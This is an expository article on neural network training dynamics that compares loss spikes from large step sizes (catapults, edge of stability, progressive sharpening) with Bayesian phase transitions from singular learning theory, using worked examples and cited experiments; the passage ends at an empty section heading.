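# Catapults and the edge of stability: training events set by step size that resemble developmental stages

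## Step size, curvature and the Bayesian account of training stages

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, often many millions of numbers, until it makes few errors on a set of examples. A number called the loss measures these errors, and a training algorithm changes the parameters step by step to reduce it. The loss seldom falls smoothly. It often stays almost flat for many steps, drops quickly and then flattens again. Sometimes it rises sharply before it falls.

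Two lines of research explain stalls and sudden changes in the training loss differently. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes learning as a series of shifts in which most of the probability moves suddenly from one region of parameter space to another as data accumulate. If a drop in the training curve is an event of that kind, it marks a stage in the network's development, and a Bayesian learner with a growing dataset would change region too. Research on optimization offers a more mundane explanation, which is that the algorithm's steps were too large for the curvature of the loss surface, so it overshot and the loss stalled or jumped. Overshooting causes both the catapult, an early rise and fall of the loss that ends in a flatter region, and the edge of stability, a long period in which the curvature stays near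 the stability limit set by the step size. An overshoot and a developmental stage can look the same on the loss curve alone.

### The stability threshold

Write L(w) for the loss at parameters w. The gradient ∇L(w) collects the slopes of the loss in every parameter and points uphill, so gradient descent moves the other way:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

The step size η is also called the learning rate. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient from all the training examples. Practitioners nearly always use a minibatch version, which estimates the gradient from a small random sample at each step, but the theory is simplest for the full batch. As η shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a continuous path called gradient flow. The loss cannot rise along this path, because it always follows the direction of steepest descent. Any rise of the loss in full-batch training therefore comes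 from the finite size of the steps.

A plateau is more ambiguous. A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero, such as the bottom of a valley or a saddle, which slopes up in some directions and down in others. Near a saddle the gradient is tiny, so progress is slow even along gradient flow. The path stays near the saddle for a while, then moves away along a downward direction, and the loss falls quickly. A flat stretch followed by a drop can therefore occur without any overshooting.

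Whether a step overshoots depends on the curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest of them is the sharpness, S. To see why it matters, take a loss with a single parameter x and constant curvature a, namely L(x) = ½ax², whose minimum lies at zero. The gradient is ax, and one step of gradient descent gives

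x(t+1) = x(t) − ηa·x(t) = (1 − ηa)·x(t)

Each step multiplies the error by the same factor, 1 − ηa. When a is below 1/η, the factor is between 0 and 1, and x approaches the minimum from one side. When a is between 1/η and 2/η, the factor is between −1 and 0, so each step crosses the minimum but lands closer to it than before. When a exceeds 2/η, the stability threshold, the factor is below −1, so each step lands farther away on the opposite side and the error grows exponentially.

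For a quadratic loss with many parameters, the same calculation applies separately to each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent diverges if the curvature in even one direction exceeds 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a quadratic whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the threshold is 22.2, above both curvatures, so gradient descent converges, with multipliers of −0.8 in the steep direction and 0.91 in the shallow one. At η = 0.11 the threshold falls to 18.2. The shallow direction still converges, with a multiplier of 0.89, but the steep one diverges because its multiplier is −1.2. After ten steps the error in the steep direction has grown about sixfold, and its contribution to the loss, which is proportional to the squared error, has grown about 38-fold. After twenty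 steps that contribution is almost 1,500 times its initial value.

At the intermediate step size, η = 0.10, the threshold is exactly 20 and the multiplier in the steep direction is −1, so the parameter jumps back and forth between the walls of the valley forever, always at the same height. The loss first falls as the shallow direction converges, then stays flat at a level set by the steep direction. Cutting the step size to 0.09 at that point multiplies the remaining loss by 0.64 per step, leaving about one per cent of it after ten steps. The loss therefore shows a plateau and a sudden drop even though the surface is a plain bowl with one minimum and nothing is developing.

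Near any point, a quadratic with the same gradient and Hessian approximates the loss of a real network, and the threshold predicts rather well when training becomes unstable. Cohen and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, using full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. When the sharpness passed that value, the parameters began to swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, further each time, as they would on a quadratic. For a while the swings were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling. About 215 steps after the sharpness crossed the threshold, the loss spiked, then came down again and continued to fall unevenly. On a true quadratic it would have kept growing without limit, so the approximation explains the onset of the instability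 but not the recovery.

### Posterior, free energy and learning coefficient

Bayesian learning involves no steps and no step size. It starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameters before any data, and combines it with n examples into a posterior, the distribution after the data. Suppose that the loss L is the average, over the examples, of minus the log of the probability that the network assigns to the observed answer. The usual losses, squared error and cross-entropy, both have this form up to constants. The posterior weight of a parameter is then proportional to

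φ(w)·exp(−n L(w))

The factor n in the exponent largely determines how strongly a parameter's loss affects its weight. A parameter of mediocre loss keeps a good share of the weight when there are few examples, but even a small difference in loss becomes decisive as the number of examples grows.

A single parameter has essentially no probability in a continuous space, so the theory compares regions. A region's free energy, F, is minus the log of the total weight over that region. A lower free energy means a larger share of the posterior, and because of the logarithm, a modest difference in free energy means a large difference in mass. A region whose free energy is lower by 5 than another's holds about 150 times as much mass. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) treats the posterior as a mixture over regions in which the region with the lowest free energy dominates and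 the rest are exponentially suppressed.

Two things lower the free energy of a region: a good best fit, and plenty of parameters that fit nearly as well. The learning coefficient, λ, expresses the abundance of near-best parameters. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by way of volume. Take a minimum of the loss and collect the nearby parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a tolerance ε. As ε shrinks, so does their volume V(ε), and apart from a possible logarithmic factor it follows a power law:

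V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

For a round bowl in two dimensions, L = w₁² + w₂², the low-loss set is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. For L = w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes and the low-loss area shrinks only as ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼. If the tolerance becomes ten thousand times stricter, the bowl keeps a ten-thousandth of its low-loss area, while the second surface keeps a tenth. The second surface is called degenerate because many changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Lower λ means more degenerate, and also simpler in the sense of Lau and colleagues, since it takes fewer bits to specify a parameter that is good enough.

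In a regular statistical model, where the loss curves upward in every direction around each minimum, λ is half the number of parameters at every minimum and so cannot distinguish one from another. Neural networks are singular models in which different parameters can compute the same function, and λ varies from one solution to another. The local learning coefficient, which is λ measured at a particular solution, can therefore help distinguish solutions.

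The link between volume and free energy takes two lines. With n examples the factor exp(−nL) leaves appreciable weight only on parameters whose loss lies within roughly 1/n of the region's minimum. Their volume is about (1/n)^λ, and minus its logarithm is λ log n. Adding the cost of the minimum itself gives, to leading order,

F = nL + λ log n

where L is now the lowest loss in the region and log is the natural logarithm. Making this rigorous for singular models takes algebraic geometry, and there are corrections: a term in log log n and a constant that depends on the prior, among other things.

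Sharpness and λ are different measurements of the same surface, and either can change without the other. The losses w² and 10w² both have λ = ½, but the second is ten times as sharp, so gradient descent diverges on it at step sizes above 0.1, compared with 1 for the first. Conversely, w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero second derivative at the origin, but their λ values are ¼ and ⅙. *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an introduction to the subject, makes this point against the old habit of judging a solution's simplicity by its Hessian, because when the second-order terms vanish, higher-order terms determine the volume of the low-loss region. If the loss curves upward in every direction at the minimum, the curvature does affect the volume, but only as a constant multiplying the power law, and in the free energy it appears among the corrections.

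Researchers can calculate λ exactly only in special cases. Lau and colleagues estimate it by perturbing a solution and measuring how much the loss rises. They sample parameters near the solution using gradient steps with added random noise and a pull back toward the solution. The estimate, λ̂, is the average excess loss of those samples over the loss at the solution, multiplied by n/log n. Small perturbations raise the loss only slightly at a degenerate solution, so λ̂ is low there. Unlike the true λ, the estimate depends on the sampler's step size, the strength of the pull and the number of samples. It can also be negative if the samples reach places with lower loss than the starting point. Differences between estimates made with the same settings are more reliable than the individual values.

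### How the posterior changes region

The two terms of the free energy grow at different rates, n against log n, and can therefore trade places. Take two regions with invented numbers. Region A has loss 0.10 and λ = 2; region B fits better, with loss 0.05, but has λ = 5. At n = 100 the free energies are

A: 100 × 0.10 + 2 × 4.61 = 19.2

B: 100 × 0.05 + 5 × 4.61 = 28.0

and A holds nearly 7,000 times as much of the posterior as B, despite twice the loss. They draw level where 0.05n = 3 log n, which happens near n = 350. The change is quick. By the formula A still has about eight times the mass of B at n = 300, and at n = 400 the ratio has turned round to between seven and eight in B's favour. At n = 1,000 A is negligible. A change of this sort, in which region of parameter space holds more posterior mass as n grows, is a Bayesian phase transition. The usual direction is from a poorer and simpler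 solution to a better and more complex one, since a region with lower loss, lower λ and a lower constant would have been ahead from the start.

The formula is an approximation for large n, so an experiment is needed to check whether it holds for a posterior at a few hundred examples. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) ran one in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a network small enough for exact calculation. The network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The input has six entries, called features, and exactly one is non-zero at a time, with a random value between 0 and 1. The middle layer has two units. The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a table of two rows and six columns, b is a list of six offsets called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W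 and b together contain 18 parameters.

Each feature's column of W is an arrow in the plane, and at the critical points the arrows form regular polygons. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a pentagon and the network does not represent the sixth feature. The 5-gon's loss is 0.06874, of which the missing feature accounts for 1/18, or about 0.056. The 6-gon represents all six features, with some interference between neighbours, and has the lowest possible loss, 0.04819.

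At these polygons, λ is half the number of independent directions in which a small move raises the loss. Rotating the whole 6-gon doesn't change the loss, so 17 of the 18 directions remain and λ = 8.5. The 5-gon can also rotate, and its idle sixth arrow (two numbers) and that arrow's bias (one number) can vary within limits without changing the loss. That leaves 14 directions and λ = 7. Since the 5-gon is simpler but the 6-gon fits better, the posterior should move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon.

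With the two leading terms alone, the crossing satisfies 0.02055n = 1.5 log n, and the solution is about n = 445. Chen and colleagues include the constant term as well. They assume that its main part comes from the prior, here a standard normal distribution, which penalizes a solution by half the sum of its squared parameters. The 6-gon needs longer arrows and larger biases and pays 6.378, against at least 3.624 for the 5-gon. The condition becomes

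0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.7535

and the crossing moves to n = 601. A correction that vanishes in importance as n goes to infinity thus shifts the prediction by some 150 examples at the sizes where the transition takes place. The free energies below follow from the values that Chen and colleagues give; the 5⁺-gon is a pentagon whose sixth bias sits at a fixed positive value.

| Configuration | Loss | λ | Constant | F at n = 300 | F at n = 600 | F at n = 1,000 |
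|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.624 | 64.2 | 89.6 | 120.7 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.628 | 70.7 | 95.1 | 124.1 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.378 | 69.3 | 89.7 | 113.3 |

To test the prediction, they sampled from the actual posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves through parameter space and visits each region in proportion to its probability. For each n they generated ten datasets, ran six chains on each, and sorted the samples by the number of corners of the shape the arrows span and the number of positive biases. The 6-gon replaced the 5-gon between n = 600 and n = 700. They also inspected clusters of samples at several dataset sizes to check that the sorting rule identified the intended polygons.

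This is good evidence that Bayesian phase transitions happen at moderate n and that the free energy formula can locate one. But the test covers a limited range of n, because below about 400 examples the posterior spreads out so much that the sorting becomes unreliable, and at n = 4,000 the chains got stuck near where they had started. The change also seems less abrupt in the samples than in the formula. At n = 1,000 the formula gives the 6-gon about 1,700 times the mass of the 5-gon, yet the samples still included a visible minority of 5-gons. Finally, the probability model as Chen and colleagues state it has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, which the tabulated losses leave out. Restoring it would move the predicted crossing to near 1,300, so the match at 600 to 700 holds only if the sampler also left it out.

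### Plateaus and drops in the same network

Chen and colleagues then trained the same autoencoder by minibatch gradient descent on a fixed dataset of 1,000 examples. They define a dynamical transition in training as the path moving from near one critical point of the loss to near another, with no other critical point in between. These transitions occur over training time, whereas the posterior moves between regions as the number of examples changes.

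One set of runs started close to a 4-gon, a high-loss configuration, and trained for 4,500 passes through the data with batches of 20 and a step size of 0.005. Most of the 30 random seeds produced no transition. In the others, every plateau was at a catalogued critical point, and λ̂ jumped each time the loss dropped. A typical run moved from one variant of the 4-gon to another and then to the 5-gon, gaining a fifth arrow on the way. A second set of 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at n = 100. Their loss curves also levelled off at the heights of the known critical points, with higher λ̂ at lower loss. The most degenerate 4-gons gave negative estimates, so only the order of the values is meaningful there.

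The plateaus in these runs are therefore places where the posterior can also concentrate, as the developmental reading of a loss curve requires. The drops fit that reading less well. The transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon is the clearest event in the posterior, but it never occurred in training. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may just be very improbable at each step, since two regions can exchange posterior mass even when a long distance or a high barrier separates them. Gradient descent went from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon instead. On the values in the table, the 5⁺-gon overtakes the 5-gon in the posterior only near n = 1,600, when the 6-gon has long been ahead of both. Chen and colleagues still conjecture that each dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian transition, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

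The connection is a working assumption for larger networks. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says the relation to training stages in transformers, the networks behind language models, is conjectural.

Overshooting cannot explain the drops in the autoencoder's loss. With a step size of 0.005, training becomes unstable only where the curvature exceeds 400. Near the standard 4-gon, the loss formula gives a curvature of about 0.4 for lengthening one of the four arrows and 2 for changing a positive bias, so the surface there is about 200 times too flat for training to become unstable.

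## The catapult: an early loss spike that ends in a flatter region

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with a step size above the stability threshold diverges because the curvature is the same everywhere. In a neural network, the curvature depends on the parameters, so an overshoot can move them to a region where the same step size is stable. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, named this the catapult effect and found a network simple enough that they could follow its training exactly.

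### A network with exact equations

The network has one hidden layer of width n. It multiplies its input, a single number x, by n weights u to get the hidden units, then combines those units using n more weights v. The output is f = (u·v)x/√n. The only training example is x = 1 with target 0, and the loss is L = f²/2, which is zero when u and v are perpendicular.

To track the curvature, Lewkowycz and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel. For every pair of training examples, this kernel measures how much a small gradient step on one example moves the network's output on the other. Its largest eigenvalue, K, stays close to the sharpness in wide networks. With one example the kernel is a single number, the squared length of the gradient of f:

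K = (|u|² + |v|²)/n

At a point of zero loss, K is exactly the sharpness, so the flatter minima of this network are the ones with smaller weights.

A gradient step subtracts (ηf/√n)v from u and (ηf/√n)u from v. Putting the new weights into the definitions of f and K gives two update equations, with no approximation:

f(t+1) = (1 − ηK + η²f²/n)·f

K(t+1) = K + (ηf²/n)·(ηK − 4)

All quantities on the right are the values at step t. The factor 1 − ηK is the multiplier from the quadratic bowl, with K replacing the fixed curvature. In an overshoot the multiplier is negative, and the term η²f²/n counteracts this because it is always positive. This term is tiny until f² becomes comparable to the width.

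In the equation for K, the −4 comes from the overlap of u and v. The step reduces that overlap, which shortens both vectors. The ηK comes from the size of the step, because adding a multiple of one vector to the other also lengthens it. The shortening is the larger effect, so K falls, as long as ηK is below 4. Both effects are proportional to f²/n, so the curvature hardly changes unless the loss is large relative to the width.

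### Three regimes

If the network is very wide and f starts near 1, the terms in f²/n are negligible at first, so K stays at its initial value K₀ and each step multiplies f by 1 − ηK₀. The step size determines what happens next.

When η is below 2/K₀, the factor lies between −1 and 1, so f shrinks to zero before K changes much. This is the lazy regime, in which the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed curvature.

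In the catapult regime, where η is between 2/K₀ and 4/K₀, f changes sign at each step and grows in magnitude until f² is of order n. K then starts to fall noticeably. K decreases at every step because ηK starts below 4 and stays there. f cannot diverge, because that would push K below zero, and K is a sum of squares.

When η is above 4/K₀, the changes in K are positive. The curvature and the output push each other up, and training diverges.

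The run below has n = 100, K₀ = 3, f₀ = 1 and η = 1. The catapult regime for this network covers step sizes from 0.67 to 1.33, and at η = 1 the stability threshold for K is 2.

| Step | f | Loss | K | Factor applied to f next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 | −1.99 |
| 1 | −1.99 | 1.98 | 2.99 | −1.95 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 7.53 | 2.95 | −1.80 |
| 3 | −6.98 | 24.39 | 2.79 | −1.30 |
| 4 | 9.11 | 41.47 | 2.20 | −0.37 |
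| 5 | −3.40 | 5.77 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 6 | −1.37 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 7 | −0.94 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.75 |

The loss rises 83-fold in four steps and is below its starting value three steps later. K keeps falling slowly and levels off near 0.18. With η = 0.5, the same network is in the lazy regime. The loss falls to about a quarter of its previous value at each step, and K ends at 2.98.

At step 4, K is still 2.20, above the threshold, yet the loss falls at the next step because the term η²f²/n has grown to 0.83 and offsets most of the overshoot. As f shrinks, this term vanishes, the factor returns to 1 − ηK, and f would grow again if K were still above 2/η. Training can therefore settle only once K has dropped below 2/η.

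The length of the spike follows from the growth rate. The output has to grow from about 1 to about √n, and each step multiplies it by roughly ηK₀ − 1, so the climb takes about

½ log n / log(ηK₀ − 1)

steps. In the example f doubles at each step and has to grow tenfold, which takes between three and four steps. A network 10,000 units wide would need about seven steps, and one a million units wide about ten. Because f² has to reach the order of n, the height of the spike grows in proportion to the width while its duration barely changes. Just above the threshold the climb is slower: with ηK₀ = 2.1, the network in the table would need about 24 steps.

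The logarithm also explains why the standard theory of infinitely wide networks has no catapult. That theory fixes the number of steps and lets the width n go to infinity, so f never gets large enough to change K, and training appears to diverge at any step size above 2/K₀. Lewkowycz and colleagues instead let the number of steps grow with log n.

In this network, the minima are the points where u is perpendicular to v, and they form one connected set. After the catapult, training ends in a flatter part of this set rather than in a separate valley. The learning coefficient there is λ = ½, the same as at every other minimum.

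A target other than 0 limits how flat that stretch can be. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two weights and target 1, where the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. Its minima lie along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and the curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂², which is never below 2 on that curve. At η = 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and training then settles where the curvature is 2.01, just under the threshold of 2.11. At any η above 1, the threshold is below 2, so no minimum is stable.

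### Tests on deep networks

The three regimes of a linear network with one hidden layer may not carry over to deep nonlinear networks, so Lewkowycz and colleagues treated them as predictions to test. They trained wide networks with squared error and plain minibatch gradient descent, measured K₀ on batches of several hundred images, and compared runs that started from the same weights but used different step sizes.

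One network was fully connected, with three hidden layers of 2,048 units, and was trained to classify MNIST handwritten digits. Another was a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The predicted boundary 2/K₀ was 6.25 for the digit network and 0.18 for the ResNet. Despite this 35-fold difference, both networks changed behaviour at the predicted step size. Below the boundary, K stayed constant and did not depend on the step size. Above it, the loss rose and fell again in fewer than ten steps, and K dropped below 2/η. In the ResNet, K rose briefly before dropping, which cannot happen in the simple model.

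The upper limit of 4/K₀ transferred less well. ReLU networks kept training at step sizes up to about 12/K₀, regardless of their other details. The limit for networks with smooth tanh units was closer to 4/K₀. Lewkowycz and colleagues suspect that ReLU adds a separate way of reducing curvature, but the 12 is an empirical constant that they have not derived.

They also tested whether training becomes ordinary again after the catapult. They took a network with one hidden layer, trained on 512 digit images, and replaced it with its linear approximation, taken either at the start or after ten steps. The approximation taken after ten steps matched the full network's accuracy for step sizes up to about 4/K₀. Within that range, nonlinear effects seem to be confined to the first few steps.

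The results on test accuracy are more mixed. The network with one hidden layer did best at step sizes near 12/K₀. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network and the Wide ResNet also did best near the upper limit when every run had the same number of steps, and accuracy dropped sharply beyond it. But this comparison favours large steps, because small steps cover less distance in the same number of updates. Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore repeated it with the product of step size and number of steps held equal, and finished every run at the same small step size. The ResNet still did best above 2/K₀, but the convolutional network's accuracy was flat up to the upper limit and unrelated to K. A catapult thus reliably leads to lower curvature, but whether accuracy improves depends on the network and on how the runs are compared. Most of the comparisons used a single initialization.

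### Other losses

Classifiers usually minimize cross-entropy, whose curvature changes with the output even in a linear model. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase*, adapted the two update equations to the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, and to the exponential loss. Write g for the error signal that drives the update. The equations become

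f(t+1) = f − ηKg + η²fg²/n

K(t+1) = K − 4ηfg/n + η²Kg²/n

When g = f, these are the equations for squared error. For a dataset of two identical inputs with opposite labels, g is sinh(f) under the exponential loss and sinh(f)/(1 + cosh(f)) under the logistic loss. Huang and colleagues proved that both losses have a catapult regime on this dataset, and they observed one in simulations on a slightly richer dataset that no straight line can separate.

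They also analysed a model with a single weight on the same two examples, and it has no catapult. Above its critical step size, the exponential loss explodes, while the logistic loss levels off without ever falling. The model has only one layer, so its loss is convex and there is no flatter minimum to move to. In the two-layer network, the curvature at the minimum depends on the size of the weights, and the overshoot can shrink them.

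The three regimes break down when a straight line can separate the classes, because the loss then has no minimum at any finite distance. They can also fail on data that no line separates. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that from certain starting points the step size has no upper limit. In its analysis, the first update raises the loss roughly in proportion to η, and the second makes it exponentially small in η. The example runs, with step sizes of 16, 64 and 256, all recover.

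### Spikes in minibatch training

With minibatches, each batch has its own kernel and so its own threshold. A step size that is safe for the whole dataset may be too large for some batches, so spikes can recur throughout training. In *Catapults in SGD*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this first with batches of one example, choosing a step size that exceeded the threshold of only one example. The loss spiked only when training used that example.

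They then trained a two-layer network on 128 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 32. At η = 0.1, below the threshold of every batch, the loss fell steadily. At η = 0.8, above the threshold of some batches, it spiked many times. In 97% of the steps where the total loss rose, the batch's threshold was below the step size. For a fully connected and a convolutional network with five layers, the figures were 96% and 95%. This is strong evidence that the rises come from overshooting, although these percentages leave out steps where the step size exceeded the batch's threshold and the loss still fell.

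Zhu and colleagues also located the spikes by splitting the error into a part along the leading eigenvectors of the kernel and a remainder. The spike appeared in the five leading directions in full-batch training and in the single leading direction in minibatch training, while the remaining loss kept falling almost without interruption. The network therefore loses little of its progress in the other directions during a spike, so the loss can quickly return to its earlier level. K dropped at every spike and otherwise mostly rose or stayed the same.

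Each drop in K raises the threshold, so a larger step size can set off another catapult. By increasing η repeatedly, Zhu and colleagues brought full-batch training to step sizes that would have made it diverge at the start. (They also link catapults to the features a network learns.)

*Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) analyzes minibatch training in a simplified model. A large spike is certain for some initial curvatures. Random variation between batches could in principle lower the curvature substantially without a large spike, but the paper proves that this is exponentially unlikely.

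### Lower sharpness without a spike

In narrower and deeper networks, the sharpness can drop without the loss rising. Kalra and Barkeshli (2023) mapped how the first steps of training change with depth, width and step size in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*. They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets on three image datasets, and averaged over ten initializations for each point in their diagrams. They write the step size as η = c/S₀, where S₀ is the sharpness before training, which puts the stability threshold for a quadratic loss at c = 2.

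As c increases, training with squared error goes through four phases. At first both loss and sharpness fall. Then comes a loss catapult, in which the loss rises briefly while the sharpness falls. At still larger c the sharpness spikes as well, and finally training diverges. The boundaries between these phases move a great deal, as two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 illustrate:

| Network | Loss spikes from | Sharpness spikes from | Training diverges above |
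|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, width 512 | c = 2.82 | c = 5.65 | c = 17.14 |
| 10 layers, width 128 | c = 36.75 | c = 39.39 | c = 48.50 |

The deeper, narrower network could be trained with steps 18 times the quadratic limit of c = 2 before its loss rose. But when Kalra and Barkeshli measured the sharpness after the first rapid changes had died down, it still began to drop steeply with step size near c = 2 at every width and depth. Step sizes between that point and the onset of spikes flatten the region in which the network trains without causing anything unusual in the loss curve.

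The term η²f²/n accounts for this in the two-layer model. Suppose f₀ = 1, K₀ = 2 and η = 1.25, so ηK₀ = 2.5, above the threshold of 2. At width 100, the first step multiplies f by 1 − 2.5 + 0.02 = −1.48, and the loss more than doubles. At width 2, it multiplies f by 1 − 2.5 + 0.78 = −0.72, so the loss falls by almost half instead of spiking. In the same step, the narrow network reaches a flatter region, with K dropping from 2 to 1.06, already below its threshold of 2/η = 1.6.

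The network's initial output also affects the value of c at which the loss begins to spike. When Kalra and Barkeshli made the output zero, by subtracting it or by initializing the last layer to zero, this value was again about the same for every width and depth. With cross-entropy the pattern was similar but noisier, and in wide networks spikes started near c = 4 instead of 2.

They also computed the loss along the straight line from the initial parameters to those reached after a catapult. If training had crossed a ridge into another basin, the loss would rise somewhere along that line. In the wide five-layer network, the loss rose only from c = 5.65, where the sharpness also began to spike, and in the deeper network it never rose. Many catapults therefore end in the basin where they started, at a point that training could have reached without the loss rising.

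### When the initial curvature is a poor guide

Lewkowycz and colleagues predict the regime from the step size and the curvature before training. That works when the step size is constant and the network starts in a sharp region, but many networks in use do not start in one. *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (Kalra, He and Barkeshli, 2025) found no early drop in sharpness at small step sizes, either in networks with small initial weights or under the maximal update parameterization (μP), which scales weights and updates so that wide networks still learn features. In both cases the sharpness rose from the start until it reached 2/η. Transformers with the usual normalization layers also start in a flat region, according to *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024). When training starts in a flat region, a step size below the initial threshold avoids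 an immediate catapult, but the network may still become unstable later.

Warmup, a common schedule that raises the step size gradually from a small value to its target, complicates the prediction further. Kalra and Barkeshli trained fully connected networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent and warmups of different lengths. One network started in a sharp region with a target step size of 32/S₀, sixteen times the initial threshold. Training diverged when it used that step size from the start. With a warmup of 64 steps, the network reached the threshold within the first ten steps, went through a catapult and continued training. Longer warmups gave the sharpness time to fall by itself, so the catapults came later and were smaller. The same initial curvature and target step size can therefore lead to divergence, a large spike or a minor one, depending on the schedule.

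A network under μP showed the reverse error. Its target step size was 1/S₀, half the initial threshold and so well inside the lazy regime. But its sharpness rose during warmup, which lowered the threshold until the rising step size reached it. The network then went through a series of small catapults for the rest of the warmup.

An early catapult can still be useful for measuring the initial threshold. Kalra and Barkeshli propose finding this threshold without computing the Hessian, by searching for the smallest step size at which the loss rises. Starting the warmup near that step size saves steps and in some cases makes warmup unnecessary.

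The solved model has no rising curvature because its target is 0, which means that K can only fall at any step size below 4/K₀. Kalra and colleagues worked out the equation for a target y. With r = f − y for the error, and again a single input x = 1, it is

K(t+1) = K + (ηr²/n)·(ηK − 4f/r)

If y is positive and the output lies between 0 and y, then f/r is negative, and both terms in the bracket increase K. A network whose output starts small and must grow to reach its target therefore becomes sharper as it learns, even when its steps are far too small to overshoot.

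## Progressive sharpening: how curvature rises to the stability threshold

A step size that is stable at the start of training may become unstable later, because in most networks the curvature of the loss surface rises as the loss falls. The curvature can reach the stability threshold after hundreds or thousands of steps of smooth training. Cohen and colleagues named this rise in curvature progressive sharpening.

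The two-layer network with one training example sharpens in this way when its target y is positive and its output f starts at 0. In the limit of gradient flow, the update equations become

df/dt = K(y − f)

dK/dt = 4f(y − f)/n

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time, and integrating gives

K² = K₀² + 4f²/n

At the end of training, f equals y and K equals the sharpness. With a width of 100 and K₀ = 1, the final sharpness is 1.02 for a target of 1 and 2.24 for a target of 10. A network 10,000 units wide would end at 1.02 with the larger target. The step size does not appear in the formula, but it sets the threshold. At η = 0.95 the threshold is 2.11, so at width 100, changing only the target from 1 to 10 makes the solution unstable.

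### Measuring the rise

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so researchers find its largest eigenvalue without writing out the matrix. They repeatedly multiply a trial vector by the Hessian, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest curvature. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few gradients. To observe sharpening on its own, researchers also have to keep the steps small enough that the sharpness never reaches the threshold, because instability there would change the sharpness curve.

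Cohen and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units at η = 2/600, which puts the stability threshold at a sharpness of 600. The same network had become unstable at a sharpness of 200 when they used η = 0.01. With squared error, the sharpness rose throughout training except for a brief dip at the start, and it never reached 600 before they stopped at 99% training accuracy.

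For larger networks, they approximated gradient flow with the Runge–Kutta method, a standard numerical method for solving differential equations. When a VGG network (a deep convolutional classifier) was trained this way on all of CIFAR-10, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, about 350 times as high. Gradient descent could follow the gradient flow path to the end only with a step size below 0.0009, and would need at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of η = 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps. The stability threshold at that step size is 12.5, only twice the initial sharpness, so a practical step size prevents nearly all of the rise.

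### Exceptions

The early dip is usually slight, and it is more common with squared error than with cross-entropy. The two-layer equations suggest one cause: if f starts negative while y is positive, K falls until f passes zero. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) gives a similar explanation for linear networks with two layers and many outputs. In these networks, the largest kernel eigenvalue is the sum of the squares of each layer's largest singular value, which is the most that the layer can stretch a vector. The weights shrink at first, while the outputs come into line with the labels, and then both layers grow. A more drastic exception is squared error combined with batch normalization, which rescales the activations within each batch. In one such convolutional network, Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness dropped steeply as soon as training began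 and never returned to its initial value.

With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually falls again near the end of training. For two classes, the Hessian is approximately an average over the examples of

p(1 − p)·∇f ∇fᵀ

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class and ∇f is the gradient of its output with respect to the parameters. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. Late in training most predictions become confident, so this factor shrinks even though the gradients keep growing. When Cohen and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes from cars, the sharpness fell at the end while K, which leaves the factor out, continued to rise. Under cross-entropy, K is therefore the better measure of whether the network itself is still sharpening.

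The same factor, p(1 − p), can also cause sharpening. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* proves that, from certain starting points, the sharpness rises at every step until it exceeds 2/η. In the paper's example, the outputs move closer to the boundary between the classes, where this factor is largest.

Minibatch training slows the rise in sharpness. Agarwala and Pennington (2024) call this conservative sharpening and derive it in a simplified model in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*. When Cohen and colleagues trained with cross-entropy and batches of eight, sharpness fell through most of training. The fall began when training accuracy was only 66%, which suggests that confident predictions did not cause it.

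### Width, depth and the amount of data

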